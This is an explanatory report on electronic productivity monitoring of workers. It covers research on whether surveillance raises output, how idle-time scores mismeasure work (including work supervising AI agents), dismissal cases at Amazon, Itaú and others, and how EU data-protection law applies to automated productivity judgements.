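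However, comparing the 180% increase in commits with the 30% increase in releases slightly exaggerates the gap, because the 180% includes commits made by async agents. These agents can't publish releases directly, so the researchers didn't calculate their effect on releases. Without the agents' commits, the increase in commits is about 140%, which is still nearly five times the increase in releases.

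A release can also contain more than it used to, so a count of releases may miss some improvement. Demirer and colleagues looked at four large app marketplaces to see whether people were using the new software. The number of new apps had risen, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not. The data leave out most software that companies write for internal use, and the researchers could judge quality only indirectly.

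Lines of code and commits are much closer to a finished product than keystrokes are. If even they have become poor guides to output, an employer has little reason to trust a score based on active time. Such a score can also understate output. Demirer told Eastwood that developers report doing in minutes what used to take a day. A developer who does this and then stops work produces as much as before with far less active time.

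### People who supervise AI agents

No published study appears to have measured how monitoring software treats people who supervise AI agents while their own keyboards are idle, but its likely errors follow from how it counts activity. Suppose a developer spends ten minutes typing instructions for three agents, twenty minutes talking to a customer while the agents work, and thirty minutes reading their code, scrolling about once a minute. Software with a two-minute idle threshold would record forty active minutes and twenty idle ones. If she read the code in long stretches without scrolling, it might record only the ten minutes of typing as active.

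The opposite error is also plausible. Some agents operate a computer through its mouse and keyboard controls. If the monitoring software counts this as the worker's input, she could appear active while at lunch. An employer could test this by running the agent on a monitored computer for an hour with nobody at the desk.

Better detection wouldn't settle how to count the time the developer spends waiting for an agent. She may have nothing else to do, or she may need its answer before she can continue. It makes more sense for the employer to count what she and the agents finish, and to check its quality, since she is responsible for the result either way.

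In October 2026, the software vendor ActivTrak announced that AI users have workdays up to 90 minutes longer than those of non-users. The analysis covered 9,140 office workers and measured the span of the workday, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Was Supposed to Make Work Easier* (2026). Such a span normally runs from the first recorded activity to the last, so it includes lunch and anything else in between.

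ActivTrak's comparison can't show that AI lengthened anyone's day, because people with heavy workloads may be keener to try AI. "Up to" refers to the largest difference, not a typical one, and a longer span is not evidence of more output. ActivTrak sells software for measuring the effects of AI at work, so it benefits from attention to the subject.

Research by the video-meeting company Zoom seems to point the other way. Royle's *Research shows workers are using AI to get away from their desks* reports that AI users gain about half an hour a day and use it for errands or exercise during the workday. Both results could be true, because someone who goes to the gym for an hour at noon and finishes work an hour later has a longer workday span but has done no extra work.

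### Does monitoring make people work better?

A poor measure of output could still be useful to an employer if it made people work harder. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, by Ravid, White and colleagues, pooled the results of earlier studies to test this and found that monitoring without an explicit purpose did not increase performance. Workers had more positive attitudes where monitoring was more transparent and less invasive.

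A meta-analysis published in *Personnel Psychology* in 2023 pooled 94 samples with 23,461 people. It found no evidence that electronic monitoring improves performance, but did find higher stress whatever form the monitoring took. This is the best single reason to doubt that scoring people pays for itself. However, an average near zero can result from gains in some workplaces and losses in others. Many of the pooled experiments also used short laboratory tasks, where nobody's job was at risk.

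Monitoring tends to harm job satisfaction more when employers use it to punish, according to *Workplace Surveillance*, a research overview from Ethical Systems. The overview also links technology that invades privacy to stress and burnout. A worker who knows her manager will ask about every idle quarter of an hour has reason to worry even if she is never flagged.

Monitoring can also make conduct worse. Thiel and colleagues, in *Stripped of Agency* (2023), first surveyed just over 100 American employees. The monitored employees were more likely to report taking unapproved breaks, ignoring instructions and deliberately working slowly. Monitoring may have led to the rule-breaking, but employers with badly behaved staff may also be more likely to buy monitoring software.

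Thiel and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with about 200 other employees. They told half of them that they would be monitored electronically, then gave everyone a chance to cheat. The people who expected monitoring cheated more. They also felt less responsible for their behaviour, perhaps because someone else seemed to be in charge of keeping them honest. The effect was weaker among people who felt fairly treated. A single experimental task can't show how much cheating to expect in an office, but the result suggests that monitoring can make people less honest.

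### Where monitoring has raised output

Several field studies have found clear benefits. In the 1990s, the American company Safelite began paying its windscreen fitters for each windscreen they installed instead of by the hour, using a computer system that tracked every job. The economist Edward Lazear found in *Performance Pay and Productivity* (2000) that output per worker rose by 44%. About half of the increase came from the same people working faster, and much of the rest from the company attracting and keeping faster workers. Fitters had to fix their own faulty installations without extra pay, so they gained little by rushing.

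*Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2015) studied 392 American restaurants that installed software to detect theft by staff. In an early version of the study, identifiable theft fell by 22%. This saved little money, but weekly revenue rose by about 7%, which was worth far more. The improvement came mainly from staff changing their behaviour rather than from dismissals. One likely reason is that waiters who could no longer steal put more effort into selling food and drink, which earned them larger tips.

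Hospitals have used electronic badges to record whether staff wash their hands. In *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring*, Staats, Dai and colleagues (2017) followed 71 hospital units for three and a half years. Handwashing increased a lot at first and then gradually declined. In units that stopped the monitoring, handwashing fell below its level before monitoring began, possibly because staff had come to see it as something they did because they were monitored.

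The economist Thomas Hubbard found in *Information, Decisions, and Productivity* (2003) that advanced on-board computers let haulage companies make 13% more use of their lorries. The computers recorded where each lorry was, so dispatchers could send the nearest one to the next job, and the company could benefit without drivers working harder.

These successes have little in common with idle-time tracking in offices, where active time is neither a product nor a service. Safelite measured fitted windscreens, which are what it sells, so the measure covered most of what mattered. The hospital directly recorded handwashing, the behaviour it wanted. The restaurant software covered only theft, but sales and tips already rewarded much of the rest of the job.

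Using monitoring to help workers rather than punish them probably matters too, though more for stress and attitudes than for output. The dispatchers in Hubbard's study used the data to plan routes, but the restaurants used their software to catch thieves, and revenue still rose. No study has varied both the completeness of the measure and its purpose in the same workplace, so it is uncertain which matters more.

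Watching workers less can raise output. In *The Transparency Paradox* (2012), Ethan Bernstein describes an experiment at a mobile phone factory in southern China, where managers could see every production line. Workers had invented faster ways of doing their jobs but hid them when a manager was near, because explaining them was more trouble than following the official method. When Bernstein put curtains around some lines, their output rose by 10–15%. The factory still counted the finished phones, but the workers no longer had to appear to follow the official method.

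### Why rewarding the measured task can backfire

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained in 1991 why a partial measure can do harm even if it is accurate. Their paper, *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, considers a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. People do some unmeasured work without reward, out of interest or pride. But their time and attention are limited, so a bonus for the measured tasks draws effort away from the others. The threat of a warning for a low score should have the same effect.

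Suppose that an insurance clerk settles claims, which the employer counts, and helps new colleagues, which it doesn't. An extra hour on claims is worth $30 to the employer. An hour of help is worth $40, because it prevents expensive mistakes. If the measure is free of luck, the best bonus for each extra hour on claims is:

Best bonus = v − s × u

Here v is the value of an hour of measured work, u is the value of an hour of unmeasured work, and s is how many hours of unmeasured work the clerk gives up for each extra hour of measured work.

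| Help given up for each extra hour on claims | Best bonus per extra hour |
|---|---|
| None | $30 |
| 15 minutes | $20 |
| 30 minutes | $10 |
| 45 minutes | $0 |
| 60 minutes | −$10 |

If the clerk gives up 45 minutes of help for each extra hour on claims, the employer does best to pay no bonus. If she gives up more than that, the employer would rather she spent less time on claims. Most measures also depend partly on luck, such as which claims arrive that day. In Holmström and Milgrom's full formula, this luck makes the best bonus even smaller, because workers dislike pay that varies for reasons outside their control.

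The argument against rewarding a measured activity is stronger for activity data than for claims because, unlike a settled claim, a minute of mouse movement usually has no value to the employer. When the measured activity is worth almost nothing, rewarding it is a mistake if it causes any loss of useful work. Data entry is an exception, because typing is most of the job and there is little else to neglect. Even there, the employer would do better to count correct entries than active minutes.

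Holmström and Milgrom argue that when an employer can't measure performance well, it may do better to pay a fixed salary and restrict outside activities than to offer bonuses. That could justify blocking gambling websites or forbidding employees to run a private business during working hours, but it doesn't support ranking people by the time they spend typing.

### Faked activity

Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, had this problem with a measure much closer to its business than keystrokes. It set branch staff demanding targets for the number of accounts and other products they sold. In 2016, regulators fined the bank $185 million because employees had opened as many as two million accounts that customers might not have authorised. The count of new accounts rose, but many were worthless to the customers and eventually very expensive for the bank.

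In 2024, Wells Fargo dismissed more than a dozen employees in its wealth and investment management business after reviewing allegations that they had simulated keyboard activity to appear to be working. Bloomberg reported this in June, citing the bank's disclosures to FINRA, the financial industry's regulator. Wells Fargo said that it did not tolerate unethical behaviour.

An employer has good reason to object to deception, especially in a business that handles other people's money, but the dismissals don't show how much work these people were doing. Someone who fakes activity while she is at the beach causes a false negative, because the software records idle time as work. Someone else might fake activity while reading a long report because she fears that the software will count the reading as idle time. Her deception prevents a false positive and may make the total working time more accurate.

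Faking also harms colleagues who don't do it. Suppose a manager questions the two lowest scorers each month in a team of twenty. If the bottom five start faking activity and rise to the middle of the ranking, the manager will question the next two people up, who have done nothing differently. One of them may be the person who reads most carefully. She now has a reason to fake activity too, and each person who fakes it makes the score a worse guide to who is working.

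## What happens to workers who are flagged?

A flag can lead to a message on the screen, a question from a manager, lost pay, a written warning or dismissal. Software almost always selects the minutes to flag. People usually approve the serious penalties, though they may know little about the worker's day beyond what the software recorded.

| Consequence | Example | What the software did | What people decided |
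|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt on the screen | Teramind's idle warning | Detected idle time and showed the message | The rule, in advance |
| Manager's question | AlphaBrook, a research company | Calculated a score | Whether to ask about it |
| Unpaid minutes | Crossover, which manages remote contractors | Recorded each ten-minute block | Whether to reject a block |
| Lower rating and pay | UnitedHealth, a health company | Recorded idle time | How much idle time should matter |
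| Written warning | Amazon's warehouses | Added up the gaps between scans | Which gaps to excuse |
| Dismissal | Itaú, a Brazilian bank | Recorded months of activity | Whom to dismiss |

### From a prompt to lost pay

The mildest consequence is an automatic message. *The Rise of the Worker Productivity Score*, a New York Times investigation (Kantor and Sundaram, 2022), reports that the British bank Barclays dropped messages such as "Not enough time in the Zone yesterday" after they caused an uproar.

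A manager may also ask about a low score. Patrick Baratta, who worked remotely for AlphaBrook, said that a manager once asked why his score had dropped during one ten-minute period. He replied that he sometimes had to use the bathroom. AlphaBrook's chief executive said the company would never assess an employee over just ten minutes. Both statements could be true, but a worker who has had to explain such a short drop will probably assume that every short drop counts.

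Workers can lose pay without anyone concluding that they did something wrong. Carol Kraemer, a finance executive, earned $200 an hour at ESW Capital, a group of software companies that used Crossover to hire and manage its staff. Crossover's tracking program photographed her face and her screen at an unpredictable moment in each ten-minute block. Some managers accepted a few blocks that showed an interruption or no activity. Beyond that, a worker could lose ten minutes' pay, or $33 at Kraemer's rate. The program didn't record work on paper, so she had to request pay for it separately.

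Kraemer said she needed 55 or 60 hours at the computer to get 40 hours counted. If she was working throughout, she effectively earned between $133 and $145 an hour. She spent some of the extra time chatting with colleagues, so her loss was probably smaller.

Managers rejected some blocks of time, and workers who knew the rules didn't submit others, so the employer's count of rejected blocks would understate the unpaid time. The software also caught real abuse. Former supervisors told Kantor and Sundaram that they had found people using bots to mimic typing and handing their work to cheaper subcontractors.

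Kraemer sued Crossover for unpaid wages and settled on terms that prevent her from disclosing the amount. In France, a real estate company deducted pay for recorded inactivity, which led to a data-protection case.

### UnitedHealth's social workers and Allina's chaplains

At UnitedHealth, idle time affected pay through performance ratings. Jessica Hornig supervised about two dozen social workers and therapists in Rhode Island, whose patients had drug addictions and other serious problems. She told Kantor and Sundaram that laptops marked her staff idle when they stopped typing for more than a short while, even if they were talking to a patient or visiting a treatment centre. Evaluations rated them from 1 to 5 on how long they were digitally engaged. Her team spent hours each week compiling other records of its work.

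Linda Eusebi worked on insurance letters from her home in California. Her computer sometimes got stuck in idle mode overnight as it shut down, which distorted her figures. Her managers knew about such faults but couldn't fix them, so they reminded staff to jiggle their mice during meetings and training, in effect asking them to fake activity to compensate for the software's errors. An employee who listened to the training without touching her mouse would have scored worse than one who followed the advice.

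A spokesman for Optum, a division of UnitedHealth, acknowledged the monitoring but said the company considered several factors and that no single measure could fully assess performance. Idle time can lower someone's pay even if it is only one of several factors, so his statement doesn't contradict Hornig. Neither she nor the company said how much money was at stake.

Allina Health, a non-profit organisation in Minnesota, scored its hospice chaplains on completed tasks instead of keyboard activity. From August 2020, the chaplains filled in a spreadsheet each morning with the "productivity points" they expected to earn, and software calculated each evening whether they had met their goals. A visit to a dying patient could earn as little as one point, a funeral earned one and three-quarters, and a call to grieving relatives earned a quarter of a point. The chaplains' jobs depended on meeting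 the standard.

The points changed whom the chaplains visited, because nursing homes offered many patients in one place, while a patient living alone across the city took much longer to reach. Heather Thonvold, a chaplain, admitted making what she called "spiritual care drive-bys". If a patient was asleep, a short talk with the nurse still counted as a visit. A chaplain could earn no more points for sitting an hour with a frightened patient than for looking in on a sleeping one. This is the loss of unmeasured work that Holmström and Milgrom described. Thonvold and a colleague, Margo Richardson, resigned in the summer of 2021.

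Allina's director of hospice called the project a success, saying that workloads had become more balanced and that patient satisfaction and staff engagement scores had risen. Uneven workloads were a real problem, and a points system could plausibly help with them. The rise in satisfaction is harder to credit to the points, since chaplains provide only part of hospice care and the pandemic changed much else in the same period. These accounts of UnitedHealth and Allina date from 2022, and either organisation may have changed its system since.

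### How gaps between scans led to dismissal at Amazon

Much of what is public about time off task comes from documents that Amazon's lawyers sent to the National Labor Relations Board, a federal agency that handles disputes over workers' right to organise. *How Amazon automatically tracks and fires warehouse workers for 'productivity'* (Lecher, 2019) cites a letter in which an Amazon lawyer said the company had dismissed "hundreds" of employees at one warehouse in about a year for missing productivity quotas. CBS News' *Amazon under fire for software that recommends firing workers* puts the number at about 300 full-time workers in Baltimore, roughly a tenth of the warehouse's workforce. Amazon confirmed to Business Insider that about 300 employees there had "turned over" for reasons related to productivity, a figure that doesn't separate time off task from slow work.

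The letter described a system that generated warnings and dismissals "without input from supervisors". However, KUOW's *Amazon denies report that it fires workers by robot* reports that, according to the same letter, managers asked workers about their absences and could stop a warning if they accepted the explanation. After several warnings, the letter said, the system dismissed the worker automatically. Amazon said its outside lawyer had been wrong about this and that it was trying to correct the record.

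Amazon's guidelines for JFK8, a warehouse in New York, support the company's claim that people were involved. Vice's *Internal Documents Show Amazon’s Dystopian System for Tracking Workers Every Minute* (2022) reports that the guidelines, which Foxglove published, were already in use in 2019. A software tool added up every gap of at least five minutes. Each shift, every manager used the tool to find the "top offender", the worker with the most time off task, and asked that person to explain the gaps. The manager then subtracted time lost to "true barriers", such as faulty equipment. If that cleared the worker, the manager could move on to the worker with the next most time off task. Personnel staff had to approve any warning.

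The software therefore determined who was questioned, and people decided whether to punish them. But those people started from the software's default assumption that the worker was at fault. The New York Times' *The Amazon That Customers Don’t See* (2021) describes how the system counted time off task against the worker unless a manager entered an accepted excuse by hand. One manager might be responsible for 50 to 100 workers. Because the search ranked workers, it would also produce a top offender on a shift in which everyone worked hard.

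The penalty depended on the time that remained after the excuses and on any warnings in the previous twelve months.

| Unexcused time in one day | No earlier warning | After a first warning | After a final warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–59 minutes | First written warning | Final written warning | Dismissal |
| 60–119 minutes | Final written warning | Final written warning | Dismissal |
| 120 minutes or more | Dismissal | Dismissal | Dismissal |

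A worker could therefore lose their job for being flagged for 30 unexcused minutes on each of three days in a year, a total of 90 minutes, but would keep it after 119 minutes in a single day.

Vice published a sample record from March 2019 that shows how much depended on the conversation with the manager. The worker had five gaps. Amazon excused an equipment fault and a trip to the bathroom. It did not excuse 15 minutes that began when he went to the wrong floor, 10 minutes of talking to a colleague, or 11 minutes he couldn't remember. The three unexcused gaps totaled 36 minutes, enough for a first written warning. If he had remembered a good reason for the 11 minutes, the total would have been 25 and he would not have received a warning.

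In another case from 2019, the tool recorded three hours and 57 minutes of time off task for one worker in a single day. The manager subtracted the hour and 12 minutes that the worker could justify. Amazon dismissed the worker over the remaining two hours and 45 minutes, which it told the labour board had been "completely unproductive". The scanner data could show only that nobody had used the scanner, and Amazon treated the lack of an accepted explanation as proof that the worker had not been working. Amazon sometimes had other evidence, such as security footage that disproved one worker's account.

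Vice also obtained a list of 18 workers whom JFK8 dismissed between 1 January and 25 February 2020 for exceeding two hours of flagged time in a day. They were a small share of the warehouse's more than 5,000 employees, but about two dismissals a week is enough for colleagues to hear about them.

The best-known dismissal is that of Dayana Santos, whose managers at Amazon's JFK8 warehouse had praised her for months. One day her bus was late, so Amazon moved her from her usual job to picking items. After lunch, a different assignment never came through and somebody else had taken her picking station. She walked around the warehouse looking for another, which added to her time off task, and Amazon dismissed her that afternoon. Amazon contested her claim for unemployment benefits, but an administrative judge sided with her, noting that she had received no warning and that Amazon hadn't proved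 she was off task.

Some flags were correct. The New York Times also found people who played games on their phones in the bathroom for long stretches, and at least one worker who considered the system fair. But the warnings may have achieved little. Paul Stroup, who led teams studying Amazon's warehouse staff, said one team found in experiments that prodding workers didn't raise productivity enough to justify the anxiety it caused. The US Senate's HELP Committee, which investigated the warehouses, reported that an internal Amazon study of injuries initially recommended changing discipline related to speed, and that company leaders rejected the idea.

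During the pandemic, Amazon temporarily stopped disciplining workers for time spent using the bathroom, cleaning workstations or keeping their distance from others, according to a guide for workers by the legal advocacy group Public Justice (2020). Because Amazon had asked managers to tell workers individually, many at JFK8 didn't know about the change until notices appeared in the summer, and until then they still had reason to hurry.

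Amazon made a lasting change in June 2021, after The New York Times had repeatedly asked about Santos. It announced that it would no longer dismiss anyone for a single bad day and that people it had dismissed for this reason could apply to return. Clark told staff that the company would average time off task over a longer period, and that the measure was mainly meant to find problems with tools and only secondarily to find underperforming workers. The JFK8 guidelines fit that purpose poorly, because their template for a warning described the lost time as a violation of Amazon's standards of conduct.

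Amazon went further in 2022, when California had new rules on warehouse quotas and a union campaign was under way on Staten Island. It told Kantor and Sundaram that it had retired the term "time off task" and that managers should look only into idle periods longer than fifteen minutes. None of the five gaps in the sample record from 2019 lasted longer than fifteen minutes, so under the new rule the manager would have had no reason to ask about any of them.

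Amazon does not appear to have announced new thresholds since then. It still measured each worker's pace in 2022, and New Jersey alleges in a 2025 lawsuit that Amazon still automates discipline over productivity. The lawsuit doesn't establish that the old rules on gaps have returned, because a worker can fall behind on pace without a long pause.

### Itaú's dismissal of remote workers

On 8 September 2025, Itaú Unibanco, Latin America's largest private bank, dismissed about 1,000 people who worked from home for all or part of the week. The bank workers' union in São Paulo later put the number at 1,175. According to The Brazilian Report, the bank had for months used apps that tracked click rates, periods of inactivity, and time spent on particular websites and task-management tools. It compared these data with the hours and overtime employees had clocked.

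Itaú presented the dismissals as a matter of honesty. It told O Popular (*Itaú demite cerca de 1 mil funcionários por baixa produtividade*) that it had carefully reviewed how employees behaved when working remotely and how they recorded their hours, and in some cases had found patterns incompatible with its principles of trust. In other words, it was accusing workers of claiming more hours than they worked.

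Low activity also played a part in the review. Bloomberg Law's *Itau's Work-From-Home Layoffs Spark Debate on Staff Surveillance* (2025) describes two lists that circulated among senior managers beforehand, one of people who allegedly broke the remote-work rules and one of people with activity below the bank's average. Supervisors formally warned about 1,000 other employees for underperformance. People drew up the lists and made the final decisions, but they relied heavily on software to choose the names.

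Some of the dismissed workers told reporters that they had met their targets, and a few had recently been promoted. This is a good defence against a charge of low productivity but a weaker one against a charge of false hours, since someone can meet every target and still claim overtime she didn't work. The bank's evidence also had a weakness, because little computer activity during an hour of claimed overtime could mean that a worker was at dinner, on the phone or reading a contract, and the obvious way to find out was to ask her.

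Folha Bancária's *Especial Itaú* (2025), a special issue of the union's newspaper, complains that the workers didn't know that they were being monitored or by what criteria, and that they received no feedback before their dismissal. Itaú maintains that it complied with Brazilian law, which allows employers to use monitoring software if they notify their staff. The bank's account could be true even if it gave employees only a general notice of monitoring, without telling them which figures could lead to their dismissal.

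The union also objects that the monitoring didn't allow for differences between departments. If that is true, months of data would not have corrected the problem. Even a small error rate could affect many people, because Itaú has about 85,000 employees in Brazil and roughly 60% of them, or 51,000, work in hybrid or remote arrangements. If software wrongly flagged 2% of that group, it would flag about 1,000 people. The bank would therefore need a very low error rate to be confident in a list of this length, though this calculation doesn't show that its system made such errors.

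Itaú at first refused to reconsider the dismissals. The union organised protests and stoppages, then asked the regional labour court to mediate. The bank made an offer after three hearings in October. On 9 October, 89.3% of those voting accepted it, according to Folha Bancária's *Vitória!* (2025). Workers with less than two years at the bank would receive four months' salary. Those with longer service would receive six months' salary plus half a month's for each year worked, up to a total of ten months' salary. Everyone would also get 9,000 reais and an extra food allowance, and those with a mortgage from Itaú would keep their preferential terms.

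Someone with five years' service would therefore receive eight and a half months' salary plus the fixed sum. Brazilian newspapers put the total cost at about 130 million reais, or an average of roughly 110,000 reais per person if everyone accepted. In return, each worker had to settle all claims arising from the employment contract. The bank also promised not to end remote work.

The payments are large for people the bank had accused of breaking its trust, but a company may pay to avoid strikes and bad publicity even when it believes it is right. The settlement did not establish whether the accusations were true. Labour prosecutors opened an investigation, and Flávio Dino, a judge on Brazil's Supreme Court, said that unions and courts must be able to examine the criteria in such software. His comment was not a ruling, and no court appears to have ruled on the dismissals.

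In June 2026, Itaú announced that from 2027 hybrid staff would have to spend more than the current eight days a month in the office, partly to speed up decisions (Jornal de Brasília, *Itaú muda home office e aumenta dias de presencial*, 2026). The union, Sindicato dos Bancários de São Paulo (2026), opposes the change and says the present arrangement hasn't reduced productivity. It also complains that employees can reach 150% of their targets and still be rated below expectations. If so, meeting targets may protect Itaú's staff less than the dismissed workers assumed.

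### Other cases from 2025 and 2026

Apart from Itaú, few well-documented cases from these two years depend on a productivity score. The closest is the case of the disabled package counter in New Jersey's lawsuit. Amazon's investigation allegedly recommended removing his write-ups, which also makes this one of the few published accounts of an employer reconsidering such a decision.

In another recent lawsuit, Glennis Von Sander-Timinski, a remote employee of Sutherland Healthcare Solutions, says the company dismissed her because she objected to AI software that photographed her through her webcam about 160 times a day, or once every three minutes. Her doctor cited anxiety and flare-ups of lupus, according to Tech Times UK's *Remote Employee Fired After Refusing To Be Photographed by an AI Tool* (2026). The reported dispute is over the monitoring itself, so it would arise even if the software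 judged her work perfectly.

Jacobin's *Pregnant Workers Say Amazon Is Violating Their Rights* (2026) describes a class action on behalf of pregnant workers at Amazon. Workers say they had to take unpaid leave when Amazon failed to provide a chair, extra bathroom breaks or lighter work in time, and that the company dismissed them for "job abandonment" once the leave ran out.

### How often flags cost people pay or jobs

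These cases show that errors in activity data can affect people's pay and jobs, but not how often this happens, because journalists and courts mostly deal with disputes. A worker has little reason to contact a reporter if a manager quickly clears the flag or if the flag was correct. Kantor and Sundaram drew on hundreds of written submissions from workers, which are useful for finding out what can go wrong but a poor basis for estimating how often it does.

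Other losses never become public. Crossover's contractors gave up pay by not claiming blocks of time they expected managers to reject. Kraemer's settlement is confidential, and Itaú's gave the dismissed workers much less reason to sue. The published cases could therefore make errors look either more common or rarer than they are.

Employers' own figures can be hard to interpret. Amazon said that less than 1% of its terminations in 2019 were for low pace or time off task. The New York Times calculated that the equivalent of about 650,000 workers left Amazon that year, so 1% would be 6,500 people if the company counts every departure as a termination, and fewer if it counts only dismissals. The percentage also leaves out workers who were warned, or who resigned because they expected a warning.

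Employers seldom publish a count that follows flags from start to finish, though one would be useful. Suppose a warehouse flags 1,000 workers in a month. Managers accept the explanations of 600 and warn the other 400. Twenty of those appeal and ten win. The employer could truthfully say that appeals overturned 1% of its flags, and a union could say that half of all appeals succeeded. In all, managers or appeals cleared 610 of the 1,000 workers, or 61%. That figure might still underestimate the software's errors, because some of the 390 workers whose warnings stood may have been working but unable to remember, hours later, what they were doing during an eleven-minute gap.

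## What does data-protection law require of an automated productivity judgement?

European data-protection law lets employers measure productivity if they can show that the monitoring is necessary and proportionate and that workers know about it. Stricter rules apply when software alone makes a decision with serious effects, such as a dismissal. The main law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied across the European Union since May 2018 and covers any information about an identifiable person. If a remote employee spends twenty minutes reading a printed contract and the software labels her "idle", the GDPR covers that label, the gap in her keyboard log and her productivity score.

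### Choosing a legal basis

Under the GDPR, an employer needs one of six legal bases before it records anything. Consent is usually a weak basis because it must be freely given, and a worker who fears for her job can hardly refuse. She could also withdraw consent at any time, and the employer would then have to stop. Consent might still work for an optional tool that shows a worker her own focus time and hides it from her manager, because she could refuse without harm to herself.

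The employment contract can justify recording an hourly worker's hours, but it seldom makes screenshots necessary. Employers in the EU also have a legal duty to record daily working time, as the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in 2019 in a Spanish union's case against Deutsche Bank. A clock-in system can meet that duty without logging keystrokes.

Private employers therefore mostly rely on "legitimate interests", which has a three-part test. The employer must have a genuine and lawful aim. The monitoring must be necessary for that aim, which it isn't if a less intrusive method would work as well. The workers' rights and interests must not outweigh the employer's. A law firm that bills by the hour has a clear interest in knowing how long each client's work took. But if its lawyers could start and stop a timer themselves, the firm would struggle to justify counting their clicks.

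Under this legal basis, a worker can object on grounds specific to her situation, such as an illness that requires frequent breaks. The employer must then stop processing her data unless it has compelling reasons to continue or needs the data for a legal claim.

National employment law can also affect the balance. When France's data-protection regulator, CNIL, examined Amazon's warehouses, it drew on a French labour-code rule that any limit on workers' rights must be proportionate and justified by the task. It also considered the fear and anxiety people may feel when they lose control of their information, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*, a commentary on the decision.

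Asking workers to explain gaps in their recorded activity can also leave the employer holding health data, which the GDPR protects more strictly than ordinary personal data. For example, a worker might explain a daily half-hour gap by naming a bowel disease.

### Collecting and keeping less

Data minimisation limits the amount of data and its detail. A warehouse picker who scanned 100 items an hour, seven hours a day, for 22 days a month would leave her employer with 15,400 time-stamped scans for that month. If the employer only wants to know whether she needs training on one task, a few weekly totals would probably be enough.

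This rule can conflict with the need for accuracy. An employer could reduce false positives by adding call records, calendars or webcam images to the keyboard log, but each addition makes the monitoring more intrusive and needs its own justification. Removing the idle label might be better, since the employer would then have no mistaken labels to correct.

Early deletion can also hurt a worker. If the software erases detailed records after seven days and a manager issues a warning after three weeks, the worker can't check which gaps led to it. The GDPR allows her to ask the employer to keep data she needs for a legal claim, but she has to ask before they are deleted. An employer could avoid the problem by deleting most records quickly but keeping those that led to a disputed flag.

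### Is a wrong "idle" label inaccurate data or an opinion?

The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and gives people a right to have errors corrected. The contract reader was working while her keyboard was still, so her right to a correction depends on whether the label means that her keyboard was still or that she was not working.

Her employer might argue that "idle" means only a lack of input. She has a good answer in the Court of Justice's ruling in *Nowak* (2017). Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, asked to see his script from an exam he had failed. The Court held that his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data, and that their accuracy depended on the purpose for which they were collected. A wrong exam answer is accurate data because the script is meant to record what the candidate knew, but the data would be inaccurate if the examiners had mixed up two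 candidates' scripts.

By the same reasoning, an entry showing twenty minutes without input would be accurate in a log kept to find faulty keyboards. The entry would be wrong if the employer used the log to calculate paid hours, because the log's purpose would then be to record working time.

Under European regulators' guidelines on profiling, revised in 2018, the right of correction covers scores and categories as well as the data behind them. In one example from the guidelines, a computer places a patient in a group at higher risk of heart disease. That classification isn't necessarily inaccurate if he never becomes ill, because it only expresses a probability. A flag that read "30% likely to have been idle" would be similarly hard to correct, but one that read "idle for twenty minutes" would be easier because it makes a definite claim about the past.

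A manager's written view that the contract reader lacks commitment is closer to an opinion. The worker probably couldn't make the employer replace it with her own view, but she could ask to add a statement and to have any false facts behind the manager's opinion corrected.

An idle label that affects pay or discipline is best understood as a factual claim, which the worker can have corrected if it is wrong. An employer could still dispute this reading, because the Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled on such a label. While the dispute continues, the worker can ask the employer to restrict its use of the disputed data.

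The GDPR also requires the employer to demonstrate that it follows the rules. That duty is hard to reconcile with a system like the one at Amazon's JFK8 warehouse, which counted unexplained time against the worker unless a manager entered an excuse. If a worker can't remember what happened during an eleven-minute gap, that doesn't show that the employer's record is accurate.

### Informing workers, assessing the risks and giving access

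Before monitoring begins, the employer must tell workers what data it collects, why, on what legal basis, how long it will keep the data and who will receive it. A sentence in the staff handbook saying that "systems may be monitored" would not meet this requirement. Workers should at least be able to learn that the software counts gaps in input, and whether those gaps can affect their pay.

The employer must also carry out a data protection impact assessment if the monitoring is likely to create a high risk for workers. European regulators list nine criteria and say that meeting two normally requires an assessment. Productivity scoring usually meets at least three, because it evaluates people, monitors them systematically and involves employees, whom regulators treat as vulnerable given the imbalance of power with their employer.

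The assessment must describe the monitoring, explain why it is necessary, and set out the risks and what the employer will do about them. An honest assessment of idle-time software would also estimate how often the software flags people who are working. The employer could estimate this by observing a few volunteers in each job for a week. If a high risk remains despite the employer's precautions, the employer must consult the regulator before the monitoring starts.

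Workers can ask for a copy of their data, and the employer must normally provide it within one month. A worker contesting a score would want a record of the individual gaps in activity and the productivity categories in use at the time, since she couldn't tell from a monthly percentage which entries were wrong.

### When software makes the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR in principle bans solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows them when they are necessary for a contract, when national or EU law authorises them, or when the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. A law that authorises such decisions must also include suitable safeguards.

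The ban would cover automatic dismissal but not an automatic message asking whether a worker is still there. It probably also covers automatic pay deductions, even small ones, because they change what the employer pays the worker for her work, which is arguably a legal effect.

Involving a manager doesn't always take the decision outside Article 22. In *SCHUFA* (December 2023), the Court of Justice considered a German credit agency that gave banks a score predicting whether a customer would repay. The agency argued that the banks made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. On the agency's view, it could have avoided Article 22 by leaving the last step to the bank, which might not have been able to explain the score.

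Suppose an outside company scores an employer's staff, and a manager dismisses everyone below 60 without looking at anything else. Under the reasoning in *SCHUFA*, the score would probably be an automated decision, even though a person signed the dismissal letters. It is less clear how far the ruling extends to an employer that runs the software itself, but there too the manager's signature would do little to show that she made the decision if she never considered another outcome. A manager who questioned the worker, checked for equipment faults and cleared some of the flagged time would probably be making her own decision.

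In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of how the procedure had used her personal data to reach the result. A complicated formula would not be enough, but the explanation could describe how different data would have changed the outcome. If the company claimed that some of the information was a trade secret, it had to show that information to a regulator or court, which would weigh the competing interests.

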